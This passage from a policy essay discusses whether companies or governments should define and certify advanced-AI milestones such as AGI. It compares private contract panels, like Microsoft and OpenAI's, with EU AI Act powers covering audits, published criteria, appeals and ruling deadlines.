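This is a good reason to let companies help design the tests, but a poor reason to let them decide what the tests are for. An engineer can say how reliably a model performs office work, but has no special knowledge of how many lost jobs should trigger public support. Microsoft would similarly leave governments with authority over requirements and "consequential decisions". It adds that governments' own expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing the most advanced models.

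A small country could instead borrow another government's definition. No company would have written it, but governments have interests too. The White House chose "Super Intelligence" partly because it "captures the promise" of the technology, a reason better suited to choosing a slogan than a legal category. Whatever a country borrows, it should keep the power to change the wording and to appoint whoever decides whether the definition has been met.

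### What a public authority could add to private contracts

A private expert panel can examine only what the contract allows. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, if necessary through access to its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers matter most when both parties to a contract would rather not raise a question. Governments also need staff who can use this access, and they compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

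Published criteria would help companies outside the original deal. Microsoft and OpenAI never published how their panel would recognise AGI, so a customer or smaller investor could not predict the panel's decision. A developer can see in advance from the annex to the AI Act which factors the Commission will consider, but not how much weight each one gets.

A contract can provide for an appeal, but normally only the parties can use it. A statute can extend the right to others affected by a decision, such as a company that builds products on the model. It can also require an authority to give reasons for its decisions, which makes an appeal more useful.

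Companies could then tie their contracts to the public finding. For that to work, the law would have to require the authority to rule within a fixed time, such as 90 days, on any model a developer submits. The parties would still need to agree whether the finding takes effect immediately or only after any appeal.
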